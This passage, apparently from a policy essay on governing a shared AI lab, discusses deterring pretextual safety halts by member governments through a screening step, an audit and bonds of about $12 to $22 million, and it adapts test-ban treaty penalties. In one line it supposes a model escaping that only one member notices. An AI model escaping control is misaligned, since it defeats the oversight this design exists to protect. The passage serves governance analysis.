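Shavell's model supports this kind of combination. He finds that when people usually, but not always, have to pay for the harm they cause, it is best to use both methods and to set a lower regulatory standard than if regulation were used alone. The lab's screen can similarly be lenient because an audit follows.

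The screen would also let the lab charge a smaller penalty. In the earlier model, a bond of about $22 million deterred a 7-day pretextual halt. If the screen ended half of these halts after 12 hours, and auditors were as accurate as before, a bond of about $12 million would be enough. A screen for plainly empty notices would probably catch far fewer, since a government can usually find one odd test result to cite. If it caught one in ten, the bond would need to be about $20 million.

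The test ban treaty's penalties need some adaptation for a lab. A government that loses the right to request inspections can still ask other governments to request them, and a few weeks' delay may not matter. But a lab member that has lost its halt right may be the only one to notice a model escaping. After a finding of abuse, the lab could instead apply the earlier rule for repeated rejected halts. The member's next halt would then start at once but soon need supporters to continue.
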